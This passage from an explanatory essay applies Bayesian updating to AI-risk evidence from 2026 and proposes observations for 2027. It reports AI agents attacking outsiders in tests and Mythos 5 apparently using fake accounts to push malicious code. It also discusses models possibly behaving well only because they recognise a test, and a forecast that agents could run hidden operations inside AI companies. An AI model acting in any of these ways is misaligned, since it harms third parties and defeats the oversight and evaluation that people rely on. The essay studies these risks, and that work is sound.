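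Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and released Fable 5 with filters, so safeguards may have prevented mass harm. If they did, six months without mass harm had nearly the same probability whether or not the risk claim is true, and the likelihood ratio should be close to 1 instead of 0.91. The reader who started at 20% would then end at 33% instead of 31%. The difference is small because six months without mass harm was weak evidence to begin with.

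The lack of catastrophe so far is mostly evidence about models with safeguards, while the incidents involved models without them. If safeguards explain the difference, a company that removes them or lets them fail should expect incidents. Companies can't always tell whether their safeguards are working. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

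### What to watch in 2027

A worried reader and a sceptic may draw different conclusions about 2027 from the July attacks. The worried reader may see an early form of behaviour that will grow more dangerous as AI improves, while the sceptic may see the result of badly designed tests, which developers have already begun to correct.

| What to observe in 2027 | Supports the worried reading | Supports the sceptical reading |
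|---|---|---|
| Agents in ordinary use, with safeguards on and tasks they can solve | They attack outsiders unasked | No such attack comes to light, despite careful searches |
| Newer models in a repeat of AISI's test that they cannot recognise as a test | They attack about as often as Mythos 5 did | They behave well |
| An open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview | Successful attacks rise steeply and cause severe damage | Defenders repair flaws in time, and damage changes little |
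| METR's reasons, if it again finds a low risk | Still only that the models lack the ability | Good evidence about the models' goals |

The second row would help settle a dispute between AISI and Anthropic. Newer Claude models behaved better when AISI replayed its July scenario, and the two organizations disagree about whether the reason was improved training or the models' awareness that they were being tested, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains.

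The third observation may come soon. In June the intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a warning about AI hacking. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes the warning to mean that governments no longer think they can keep such abilities away from malicious users. If so, 2027 will be a better test of the danger from misuse than 2026 was, because anyone will be able to remove the safeguards. We will learn less about whether AI attacks people on its own initiative.

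At the end of August, Cotra also forecast that within six months AI agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and keep it running. If testers find by the end of February 2027 that agents clearly can't do this, she was wrong about the pace. If agents can do it, her forecast was right, but that wouldn't show whether any of them would do it unasked.

Readers can set their likelihoods for these observations now. Suppose someone who has reached 31% thinks an unprompted attack in ordinary use during 2027 has a 50% chance of happening if the risk claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Such an attack would raise their estimate to 69%. If investigators search carefully and find none by the end of the year, the estimate should fall to 20%, where it started.
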